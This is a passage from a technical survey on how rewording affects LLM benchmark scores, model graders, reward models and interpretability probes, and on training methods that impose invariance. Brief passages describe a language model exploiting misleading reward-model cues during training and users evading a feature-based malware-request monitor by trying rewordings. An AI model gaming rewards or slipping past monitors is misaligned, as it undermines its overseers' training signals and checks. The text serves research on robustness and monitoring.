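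Real models also differ in this way, though less sharply. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings. But the share of questions answered correctly in all five wordings was 10.0 points higher for LLaMA-3 8B, and the share answered correctly in at least one was 9.3 points lower. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages and found that these two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in about half the pairs.

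Rewording changed the median model's result on 55 percent of TruthfulQA questions, 37 percent of MMLU questions, and 20 to 24 percent of questions on two mathematics benchmarks and one software tool-calling benchmark. Testing more wordings could only increase these shares. On about 15 percent of TruthfulQA questions, most other wordings gave a different result from the benchmark's own wording, so an error analysis based only on the benchmark's wording would be misleading.

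Letting models reason before answering had mixed effects. On the elementary mathematics problems of GSM8K, it increased Qwen3 models' accuracy, and it increased the share of questions they got right under every wording more. On MMLU, it reduced average accuracy by 3.0 points and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording by 10.9 points.

### Typos, stray punctuation and paraphrases

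The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of edit. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the loss in percentage points for three of the models they tested. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful edit of that kind on each benchmark, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
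|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces and the like | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Both commercial models handled stray punctuation far better than the small open model, but typos hurt the performance of all three. The models had to write the letter of their answer, so the probability-based scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised can't explain these losses.

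Other features of the experiment make the losses look larger than those a typical user would experience. Picking the most harmful edit after seeing the results favours large losses, and each model answered each prompt only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, missing small words and extra spaces, the average loss was 2.8 points, falling to 2.4 when the model reasoned step by step.

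GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions, which would help explain why most models lost so little accuracy. The small losses are also in average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. This figure overstates the effect, because even one swap between two nearly tied models counts as a change. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings most, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed them least.

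A model that is robust to one kind of edit may not be robust to another. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model could be stable under paraphrase but not when the answer options were reordered, and that prompts had their largest effects on questions about values and beliefs. A single robustness score would not show these differences, much as the Jacobian norm does not show which input changes move a representation.

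### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models are more reliable on simple tasks, but still not completely so. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or putting a list in order.

The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill and reasoning. At least three of four people had to solve the original without tools, which typically took them about a minute. Every model answered each prompt six times.

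The variants preserve the logic of the task but not always the answer. One family shows coloured lettering and asks for the colour of each word's second letter. Its variants use different pictures and ask about the third letters, vowels or second consonants. Because the correct answer changes with the question, this is closer to a test of equivariance than of invariance.

A model does well on the main measure only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets $c$ of its six attempts at a prompt right, the chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all right is

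$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A prompt with five right answers out of six has a value of 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the values for its four prompts, so one wrong answer in 24 attempts reduces it from 1 to 0.33. The table shows the average scores of the top five models. The last column shows the family score calculated as if failures on the four prompts were unrelated.

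| Model | One attempt (%) | Four attempts at one prompt (%) | All 16 (%) | All 16 if failures were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 77.4 |

If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts in a family were unrelated, its family score would be 0.938 to the fourth power, or 0.774. If the model instead lacked particular skills altogether, it would fail whole families at a time. In the extreme case, where it failed either all four prompts or none, its family score would be 0.938. The observed score of 0.805 is much closer to the figure for unrelated failures, so failing one prompt is only weak evidence that a model will fail the other three. Much of the fall from 96 to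 80 percent comes from small failure rates accumulating over 16 attempts.

Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts.

Different models often failed the same prompt, so the failures weren't necessarily a response to arbitrary wording. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Something probably made it harder for all these models, such as an object partly hidden in the picture. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers.

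The score reflects more than sensitivity to rewording. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost as well on four attempts as on one, so nearly all of its remaining failures were consistent.

Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed. The scores therefore measure performance on known weak spots rather than everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the prompts were complete, so they had no part in the first selection. Human performance on the main measure is unknown because people made one attempt each at the original prompts and never saw the variants. They were right 90.8 percent of the time, below the best models' single-attempt scores.

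Reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score rose from 57 percent at low reasoning effort to 98 percent at the highest on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 84 to 90 percent on visual tasks.

A smaller group of errors, about 8 percent of wrong answers, had the opposite problem of too much invariance. The model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition. Jacobsen and colleagues described the same fault in image networks.

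### Models that grade other models

Hua and colleagues address rigid scoring by using a language model as the grader, but the grader also needs a prompt, which can be worded in different ways. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade the same material under five wordings of the instructions. The question was "Is the response understandable?" in one wording and whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend" in another.

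They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two gradings agree on 80 percent of cases but would agree on 70 percent by chance, kappa is only 0.33. Across the tasks and models, kappa averaged 0.40 between wordings. It was 0.89 when the graders received identical instructions repeatedly, and 0.80 when people worked from the reworded instructions.

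The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Another agreement measure from the same human study was only 0.63. People also gave the wordings 76 out of 100 when rating whether they required the same evaluation, so some of the graders' disagreement may reflect real differences between the instructions. On a scale of 1 to 10, Fleiss' kappa also counts scores of 7 and 8 as complete disagreement, but this can't explain the low agreement on yes-or-no questions about dialogue, where kappa averaged between 0.26 and 0.39.

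Graders were more consistent on more concrete tasks. Kappa averaged 0.69 for judging whether the evidence supported an answer, compared with 0.28 for rating open-ended replies. For judging whether an answer matched a reference, as Hua and colleagues' grader did, kappa averaged 0.47 and was 0.85 for the best model. Those grades were on a five-point scale, while Hua and colleagues needed only a yes or no. On ARC-Challenge, their results hardly changed when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as grader, and human graders reached similar verdicts. Their main conclusion therefore seems safe, but other uses of model graders may not be.

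Rewording the instructions sometimes changed which model ranked first. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on answers to factual questions, the positions changed in 43 percent of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. In one dialogue test, the ranking never changed.

Combining grades from several wordings might help. Subasic and colleagues found that grades agreed better with human judgments when they kept only cases where more than half of the five wordings gave the same grade. But this excludes cases with no majority, which are probably the hardest. When they used the average grade for those cases, the method did worse than averaging the grades in every case on two of the three datasets.

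### Reward models

Reward models are graders whose scores developers use to train a language model or to pick the best of several replies. If an irrelevant feature raises a reply's score, training can push the language model towards that feature.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models of the time with 28 kinds of edit. Each test item contains a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and the reward model should give the good one a higher score. The edits preserved the meaning or at least left the good response better than the bad one.

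The clearest failure involved the layout of mathematical answers. In RewardBench, the benchmark Wu and colleagues based their test on, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When they swapped the two layouts, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Because the layout alone identified the correct solutions in the original test, a high score there didn't prove that a model could check the mathematics.

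Ordinary paraphrases did less harm than most of the other edits. The losses below, in percentage points, are for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

| Type of prompt | Loss from paraphrases | Average loss from other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Some of the other edits were deliberately misleading. One added the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. If such comments mislead a reward model, a language model could exploit that weakness during training, but ordinary users would rarely trigger it.

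The edits also changed how the reward models ranked by accuracy. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Some edits changed the scores considerably even when the preferred response stayed the same. This can matter in training methods that use the size of the score as well as the ranking of responses.

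## Wording and meaning inside language models

Probes, steering directions and other interpretability tools work on a language model's internal vectors, or activations. A tool built with one wording may therefore fail on another, even when the model's answer stays the same.

### Rewording compared with changing the meaning

*Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) compared rewordings with changes of meaning in seven language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. For each of 1,400 sentences, a language model wrote about 24 rewordings and 21 changes of meaning. One of the original sentences is "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?" A rewording begins "What's the deal with battery storage", and a change of meaning replaces "battery" with "capacitor". Ahtesham and Zhong recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence, from one intermediate layer of each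 model.

In all seven models, changes of meaning moved the activations less along 256 random directions than rewordings did. The squared movement from changes of meaning was 0.57 to 0.86 times that from rewordings. Random directions sample the space roughly evenly, so the same should hold for the activations as a whole.

This doesn't mean that the models respond more to style than to meaning, because the rewordings often replaced most of the sentence, while many changes of meaning replaced one word. A rewording that turns a question into an instruction may also replace the final question mark with a full stop, which changes the token whose activations Ahtesham and Zhong recorded. They also tested two of the models on 210 pairs in which the paraphrases stayed close to the original and each change of meaning affected only a word or short phrase. On these pairs, the ratio was 1.32 for Qwen2.5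 and 1.54 for Mistral, so the changes of meaning moved the activations further than the paraphrases did.

### Paraphrase drift in BERT

Rajput made a similar measurement in BERT, an older language model often used to turn a sentence into a single vector. The paraphrases replaced words with synonyms, and drift is the average unsquared distance the vector moved. Fine-tuning BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews raised this drift from 0.0244 to 0.0375, so the vector became more sensitive to wording in absolute terms.

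Rajput also divided the paraphrase drift by the drift under comparable edits that were not paraphrases. This ratio fell from 0.765 to 0.681.

| Model | Paraphrase drift | Ratio | Implied drift under other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.0244 | 0.765 | 0.032 |
| Fine-tuned on sentiment | 0.0375 | 0.681 | 0.055 |
| Fine-tuned with encoder matching | 0.0033 | 0.633 | 0.005 |

Ordinary fine-tuning increased the paraphrase drift by 54 percent and the drift under other edits by about 73 percent. The ratio of paraphrase drift to other drift therefore fell, which means the representations became more invariant to paraphrase relative to other edits. Like the class-layout ratio, this ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale of the vectors. It is the better guide for nearest-neighbour search, which depends only on relative distances. The larger absolute movement would still affect a probe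 trained before the fine-tuning and kept unchanged.

The last row shows that drift alone can also mislead in the other direction. Encoder matching reduced paraphrase drift by 91 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it reduced drift under other edits by almost as much. The representations mostly became less sensitive to edits in general, and only a small part of the improvement was specific to paraphrases.

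The ratio was also lower in larger pretrained models: 0.860 for DistilBERT, 0.765 for BERT-base and 0.742 for BERT-large. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because there are only three models and DistilBERT was trained partly to imitate BERT-base. All three are also very small by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters. Ahtesham and Zhong's experiments show that any such ratio also depends on the edits chosen for the comparison.

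Rajput's lower bound on an encoder's response doesn't explain the increase in drift. Rajput treats the choice of synonym as adding roughly no information about sentiment once the meaning is known, which makes the bound zero.

### Directions for meaning and directions for surface form

Rewording a sentence and changing its meaning may move a model's activations in different directions, which a total distance can't show. If so, a tool could read only the directions that change with meaning. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) proposed in *Invariant Features in Language Models* that the activation space around each sentence splits, at least approximately, into these two sets of directions.

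Their method subtracts the activations of the original sentence from those of each edited version. It then computes one covariance matrix for the movements under rewording, $S_{\text{word}}$, and one for the movements under changes of meaning, $S_{\text{mean}}$. The directions for meaning are the vectors $v$ with the highest values of

$$\frac{v^\top S_{\text{mean}}\,v}{v^\top (S_{\text{word}} + \epsilon I)\,v},$$

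where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose there are two coordinates. Rewording produces a mean squared change of 9 in the first and 1 in the second, while changing the meaning produces a mean squared change of 4 in both. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the ratios of meaning change to rewording change are 0.44 and 4, so the method selects the second coordinate. Principal component analysis would select the first because its total variation is larger.

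Dasgupta and colleagues tested nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters on 1,400 original sentences. Each sentence had 20 rewordings and 20 changes of meaning, and half of the changes of meaning stayed on topic. For "What is the official language of France?", one change of meaning asked about the national currency and another asked about the longest river in South America. The researchers estimated the directions from half of the edits and tested them on the rest. In their example Llama model, the highest ratios generally increased with depth, and the separation was strongest in the middle and late layers.

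The estimates use very little data per sentence. Ten rewordings can move the activations along at most ten of several thousand directions, so a direction can look insensitive to wording only because none of the rewordings moved the activations along it. Ten changes of meaning can likewise define at most ten directions with a ratio above zero, but the main analysis kept 32.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing part of the activations and measuring how the output changes. They replaced the original sentence's component along the directions for meaning with the same component from another sentence, the donor, and left everything else unchanged. They also did the reverse, replacing everything except that component. The table gives the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after each swap, as a range across the nine models.

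| Part replaced | Donor is a rewording | Donor has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for meaning | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 |
| All other directions | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 |

The first row supports the proposal. The same few directions had about eight to ten times as much effect when the donor had a different meaning, and the donors were edits not used in the estimation.

The second row is harder to reconcile with a clean split, because replacing the supposed surface part with that of a rewording changed the output about three times as much as replacing the meaning part did. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the surface part probably still contains some information about meaning. Another possible reason is that the next token should depend partly on style, since a casual question may call for a casual reply. In either case, a tool that discards the surface part loses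 information the model uses.

### One set of directions for all sentences

The directions in that study are specific to each original sentence, which limits their use. Ahtesham and Zhong looked instead for 256 directions, which they call atoms, that would work for every sentence in a given model. If $A$ is the matrix of these directions, training minimises a weighted sum of two main terms:

$$\|\Delta_{\text{mean}} - A\alpha\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \|A^\top \Delta_{\text{word}}\|^2.$$

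The first term is small if the atoms can reconstruct the movement $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ caused by a change of meaning. Each reconstruction may use at most 32 atoms, weighted by the coefficients $\alpha$. The second term is small if a rewording hardly moves the activations along the atoms. A further penalty discourages atoms that nearly duplicate each other.

Along the atoms, changes of meaning moved the representations 1.05 to 2.05 times as much as rewording did, compared with 0.58 to 0.93 times as much along the principal components. The atoms accounted for roughly half of the squared movement caused by a change of meaning.

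The ratios behind this average varied widely by type of edit. In four models with figures for each type, inserting or removing a negation gave ratios of 1.69 to 4.82, while replacing one entity with another, as in the battery example, gave only 0.49 to 0.58. A typical rewording therefore still moved the activations more along these supposedly semantic directions than a change of subject did. A monitor that reads the atoms might easily detect a "not" but misclassify a question about capacitors as a rewording of one about batteries.

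Ahtesham and Zhong used the same held-out edits to choose the best version of each model's atoms and to report its score, so the main ratios may be slightly optimistic. Stricter tests gave mixed but mostly positive results. On original sentences not used in training, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.76. When they withheld two of the eight rewording styles during training, the ratio stayed above 1 for those styles in every model. The atoms worked best on questions and passive sentences, and worst on simplified and verbose rewordings.

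The results also depended on which model wrote the rewordings. Atoms trained on edits written by Qwen2.5 kept only 31 to 68 percent of their ratio when tested on edits written by Mistral, although the ratio stayed above 1. When atoms trained on Mistral's edits were tested on Qwen2.5's, the ratio increased. A set of directions may therefore reflect how the model that wrote the training edits tends to reword text.

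Individual atoms were only partly reproducible. Ahtesham and Zhong trained each set five times from the same starting directions and matched the atoms between runs. The average cosine between matched atoms was 0.66 to 0.77, and between 24 and 47 percent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.9. The space that the atoms spanned was more consistent from run to run than the atoms themselves, which is a reason not to interpret every atom individually.

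A search task tested how well a model's activations could match a reworded question to its original among all 1,400 by cosine similarity. With the full activations, the correct question ranked first 29 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.07 percent for random guessing. So the activations preserve a lot of meaning, but for most rewordings a different question was closer than the original. Mistral's success rate was 70 percent for formal rewordings and 29 percent for verbose ones.

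Searching with the 256 atom coordinates beat searching with the full activations in only two of the seven models, and only slightly, but it beat searching with 256 principal components in all seven. Reducing sensitivity to wording therefore helps when the number of coordinates is fixed, but the discarded coordinates also contained information that distinguished one question from another.

### What a successful probe establishes

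If a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, researchers may conclude that the model represents truth as a direction. Haller and colleagues reported in 2025 that these directions weaken as the text looks less like the model's training data. A probe tested only on conventionally written statements could therefore seem reliable but fail on the same facts in an unusual form.

Some failures of this kind would be easy to repair. Suppose a probe gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones a score of −1, and calls anything above zero true. If typos lower every score by 2, the probe calls every statement false, but moving the threshold to −2 separates the two groups perfectly again. If the difference between the groups shrinks, as it does when the direction weakens, moving the threshold can't restore it.

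Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A network with enough units computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property, even if the network's own weights are random. In a simulation with two underlying factors, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

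They therefore also run the prediction in reverse and measure how much of the representation's variance a linear function of the factors can explain. For example, suppose one coordinate equals a factor $z$ with variance 1, and another is a curved function of $z$ with variance 9 that is uncorrelated with $z$. A probe recovers $z$ perfectly from the first coordinate. But a linear function of $z$ explains only 1/10 of the representation's variance, so the direction the probe found is a minor part of the geometry.

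In the simulation, this share was about 0.2 for a wide untrained network and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay to output the factors. Without weight decay, the trained network's share was 0.78, although the probe was just as accurate. As with the linear autoencoders in an earlier section, weight decay changed the geometry but not what a linear head could decode.

Real encoders were much further from a simple linear representation. For DINOv3, a large image model, probes explained 88 percent of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Those positions explained only 18 percent of the variation in the representation, compared with 2 percent in an untrained copy. The positions are only twelve numbers, which could not have explained all of the variation. In one of the two drawing styles, any twelve numbers could linearly explain at most 61 percent, and the positions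 explained about a third of that.

The second drawing style is a visual counterpart to rewording, because the objects' positions mean the same in both styles. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The raw predictions were far worse than always guessing the average position, even though the researchers had centred the features within each style. Rescaling the predictions with examples from the new style made them better than that guess, but still poor. So the style change altered the scale of the probe's output and also made the probe's direction less predictive of position.

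Kutluozen and colleagues expect the same tests to work for language models but ran them only on image models. A low score in the reverse test doesn't prove that a model fails to represent a factor, because the model may encode it faithfully along a curve or in a direction with little variance.

Whether a property looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on games of Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy. The survey also lists properties that several language models represent in other shapes, such as circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers in addition problems.

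Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. They cite a set of word vectors that solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but under 30 percent in a larger one. The wording of the examples is part of the dataset, so a probe that works on one sentence template supports a claim about that template. Testing the probe on rewordings can show whether the claim extends further.

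### Sparse autoencoder features across wordings and languages

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for interpretable directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. The usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, but it does not directly require a feature to respond equally to two wordings of the same thought.

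Ahtesham and Zhong provide indirect evidence that this matters. When they trained their atoms to reconstruct changes of meaning without the penalty on rewording, reconstruction improved slightly, but the ratio of meaning to wording fell to between 0.58 and 1.02. They call this control similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructed differences between sentences and had only 256 directions. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations themselves and usually has far more features. The result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee invariance, but it doesn't measure how often real sparse autoencoder features fail under rewording.

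Some features also appear to generalise across very different forms. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and even to pictures of it, so the feature could not depend only on particular English words. Strengthening it steered the model's output towards the bridge.

Such examples show that a feature can respond to many forms of a concept, but a feature used for monitoring must respond to nearly all of them. Suppose a feature for requests to write malware is active in ten languages but misses one rewording in five. It would look abstract in a list of its strongest activations, but a user who tried a few wordings would soon get past the monitor. Famous landmarks may also be an easy case, because their names and the words around them identify them clearly. The low ratios for entity replacements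 suggest that finer distinctions, such as between two kinds of storage device, are less reliable.

### Information present and information used

A probe can work for every wording even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The appended-coordinate argument showed that a head can ignore a coordinate, and a probe can still read that coordinate. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the information affects the output.

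Ahtesham and Zhong added atoms to the activations of an original sentence, in the amounts their method had assigned to a particular change of meaning. This moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the changed sentence, closing 8 to 28 percent of the gap in the median case. When they ran the test in reverse, the same atoms in shuffled amounts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses some of the information in these directions. But the amounts came from the same pair of sentences used in the test, so the result doesn't show that a direction found with one wording would have the same effect with another.

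In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) studied short prompts that connect names to properties. A direction fitted on one type of query could also rank the relations between unseen names under another type. The model therefore represented the information in a form common to both types of query.

Editing the relation had a less stable effect on the answer. Shu made the same edit in Qwen2.5 with the prompt presented directly and indirectly, keeping the possible answers, "red" and "blue", the same. On average, the edit favoured one answer by 0.0065 logits with the direct prompt and the other by 0.0018 with the indirect one, though both effects are tiny. In Llama-3.2, the effect depended on the vocabulary.

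Suppose an edit raises two hidden units by 1 each. If the later layers weight these units by 3 and −1, the edit raises the score for "red" by 2. If presenting the prompt differently changes the weights to 1 and −3, the same edit lowers the score by 2. A probe that adds the two units together would detect the edit equally well in both cases.

Shu found a related reversal in an image model, where two outputs were computed from the same activations. When Shu weakened one group of 384 units' response to a change of background, the background's effect increased on one comparison between classes and decreased on another. So whether those units strengthened or counteracted the background's effect depended on which comparison Shu measured.

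Shu cites several earlier studies in which fixed steering vectors were unreliable across prompts or even had the opposite of the intended effect. A probe trained on the same property might still be accurate on all those prompts, because the property can stay readable even when later layers use it differently. Checking a steering vector therefore requires measuring its effect on the output for each kind of wording it will be used with.

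## Training and design methods that impose invariance

Designers can use a network's architecture, its training data or an extra term in the loss to restrict the representations it learns. Nearly all of these methods require someone to decide which changes to the input are irrelevant. If that decision is wrong, the network loses information it needs.

### Architectures with built-in symmetry

When the irrelevant changes form a known symmetry, a designer can make a network exactly invariant to them. For quarter turns of an image, the simplest way is to encode all four rotated versions and average the vectors:

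$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} h(r^k x),$$

where $r$ turns the image by 90 degrees. Turning the input only changes the order of the four terms, so the average stays the same. This holds for every image and any weights, even before training.

Equivariant architectures build a symmetry into each layer. For quarter turns, a layer applies each filter in four orientations and produces four grids of features. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each grid and moves it into the next orientation's place. The last layer can average over positions and orientations to get an invariant vector, or it can keep the orientations for a prediction head to use.

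Processing extra orientations takes more computation, and invariance is guaranteed only for the chosen symmetry. A 30-degree turn doesn't map the pixel grid onto itself, so it requires interpolation, which makes the invariance approximate. Replacing one camera with another, or paraphrasing a question, has no simple formula to build into a layer. Training also can't remove an exact symmetry that is built in. If a network is invariant to half turns, a 6 and the 9 made by turning it upside down have the same vector, so no head can tell them apart.

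### Data augmentation

Augmentation requires only a way to produce altered copies of the inputs. Training then minimises the average loss over those copies and leaves the labels unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\big[\ell(f(gx),\,y)\big],$$

where $g$ is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a shift, some noise or a new background. There is no guarantee for inputs unlike the training copies, as Azulay and Weiss argued for shifted photographs.

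A linear model shows what noisy copies do. If the prediction is $w \cdot x$ and the noise $\delta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2 = (w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

Adding noise to the inputs is the same as penalising the predictor's slope, and the penalty applies to useful inputs too. Suppose a predictor has one input with variance 1, and the label equals that input. Adding noise with variance 0.25 lowers the best weight from 1 to 0.8.

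This penalty applies to the whole predictor, so it doesn't stop an encoder from amplifying a nuisance factor that the head ignores.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the most harmful small change instead of a random one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training often uses projected gradient descent, which changes an image's pixel values in small steps that increase the loss, keeping each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Training then updates the network's weights on the altered image. Rajput used 20 steps, so each update took roughly 20 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search can miss the most damaging change within the limit, so a network that resists the changes it finds isn't provably robust.

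Adversarial training discards faint patterns. If input $i$ of a linear classifier has an average strength $\mu_i$ in the direction of the correct label, giving it a positive weight $w_i$ adds $\mu_i w_i$ to the average margin, but an attacker can subtract $\varepsilon w_i$. The input is therefore worth using only if $\mu_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With Rajput's limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, a pattern with an average strength of 0.01 isn't worth using, even if a thousand such patterns together would identify the class reliably. This is one reason why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images.

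### Contrastive losses

Self-supervised methods use altered copies without labels. A contrastive loss takes two altered copies of each image, with vectors $z_i$ and $z_i'$, and rewards the encoder for placing each copy closer to its partner than to copies of the other $N-1$ images in the batch:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j')/\tau)}.$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the loss depend more on the most similar negatives. If the encoder assigned the same vector to every image, all the cosines would be equal and the loss would be $\log N$, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. To get a lower loss, the encoder has to give copies of the same image similar vectors and keep the vectors of different images apart.

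Many of these methods apply the loss to the output of a small extra network and discard that network after training. The representation that people keep can therefore be less invariant than the vectors used to compute the loss. This may partly explain why Zöllner and colleagues found that none of their seven encoders was fully invariant to the changes they tested.

The choice of alterations determines what information the encoder discards. If they include random colour changes, the two copies of a bird photograph have different colours, so encoding colour moves their representations apart. Training therefore favours discarding colour, even though it may be the only difference between two species of finch.

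### Shaping the whole distribution

VICReg prevents collapse without comparing each image with the others. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\|z_i-z_i'\|^2+\mu\sum_j\max(0,\,1-s_j)+\nu\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over a batch and $C_{jk}$ is the covariance between two coordinates. The $\lambda$ term rewards invariance, the $\mu$ term keeps every coordinate varying from image to image, and the $\nu$ term discourages coordinates from duplicating each other.

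Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) specifies the entire distribution. Its loss combines a prediction task, in which the vector for one view of an image must predict the vector for another, with a regulariser that pushes the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian. This is a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The regulariser projects the vectors onto random directions $a$ and compares each projection with a standard Gaussian by means of the characteristic function, which should satisfy

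$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{it\,a\cdot z}=e^{-t^2/2}.$$

If this holds for every direction, the whole cloud is an isotropic Gaussian. The method has one trade-off setting, and its memory use and computation grow linearly.

LeJEPA's regulariser pushes the trained vectors toward an isotropic Gaussian distribution, but Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the vectors don't reach this target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the part of the loss that aligns different views makes length depend on direction. Das and Chaudhari replaced the regulariser with one that controls the distributions of length and direction without requiring the two to be independent. On ImageNet, this matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

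An encoder can be unstable even if its outputs follow a perfect Gaussian distribution. For example, one encoder might smoothly map an input spread evenly between 0 and 1 to a Gaussian. A second encoder could multiply the input by 1,000, keep only the fractional part and apply the same map. Its outputs would have exactly the same distribution, but its slope would be 1,000 times as steep at matching points. Chung and Kim similarly criticize the usual losses for image encoders, which shape the distribution of the vectors but constrain the local response to the input only indirectly.

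### Training across several environments

Someone who can't list the irrelevant changes can instead collect data from several environments, such as hospitals, and look for patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2019 called invariant risk minimisation. It looks for a representation on which the same head is optimal in every environment. The practical form adds the penalty

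$$\sum_e\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The penalty is zero if slightly scaling the predictor's output up or down wouldn't help in any environment.

In the scanner example, the severity score is $y = s + an + \varepsilon$. Suppose the artefact's coefficient $a$ is 0.3 at one hospital and 0.1 at another. For a predictor $s + bn$, the derivative at each hospital is $2b(b-a)$. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both hospitals gives $b = 0.2$, with derivatives of −0.04 and 0.04. Only $b = 0$ makes both derivatives zero, so a strong enough penalty removes the artefact. Removing it raises the average avoidable squared error at the two training hospitals from 0.01 to 0.05, but lowers the error at a new hospital with a coefficient of −0.3 from 0.25 to 0.09.

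If the coefficient were 0.3 at both training hospitals, the predictor with $b = 0.3$ would also have no penalty, and training would keep the artefact. Training would also tend to discard a genuine sign of disease if its relationship with the label differed between hospitals, perhaps because one treats older patients. The choice of environments therefore matters as much here as the choice of alterations does in augmentation.

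### Encoder matching

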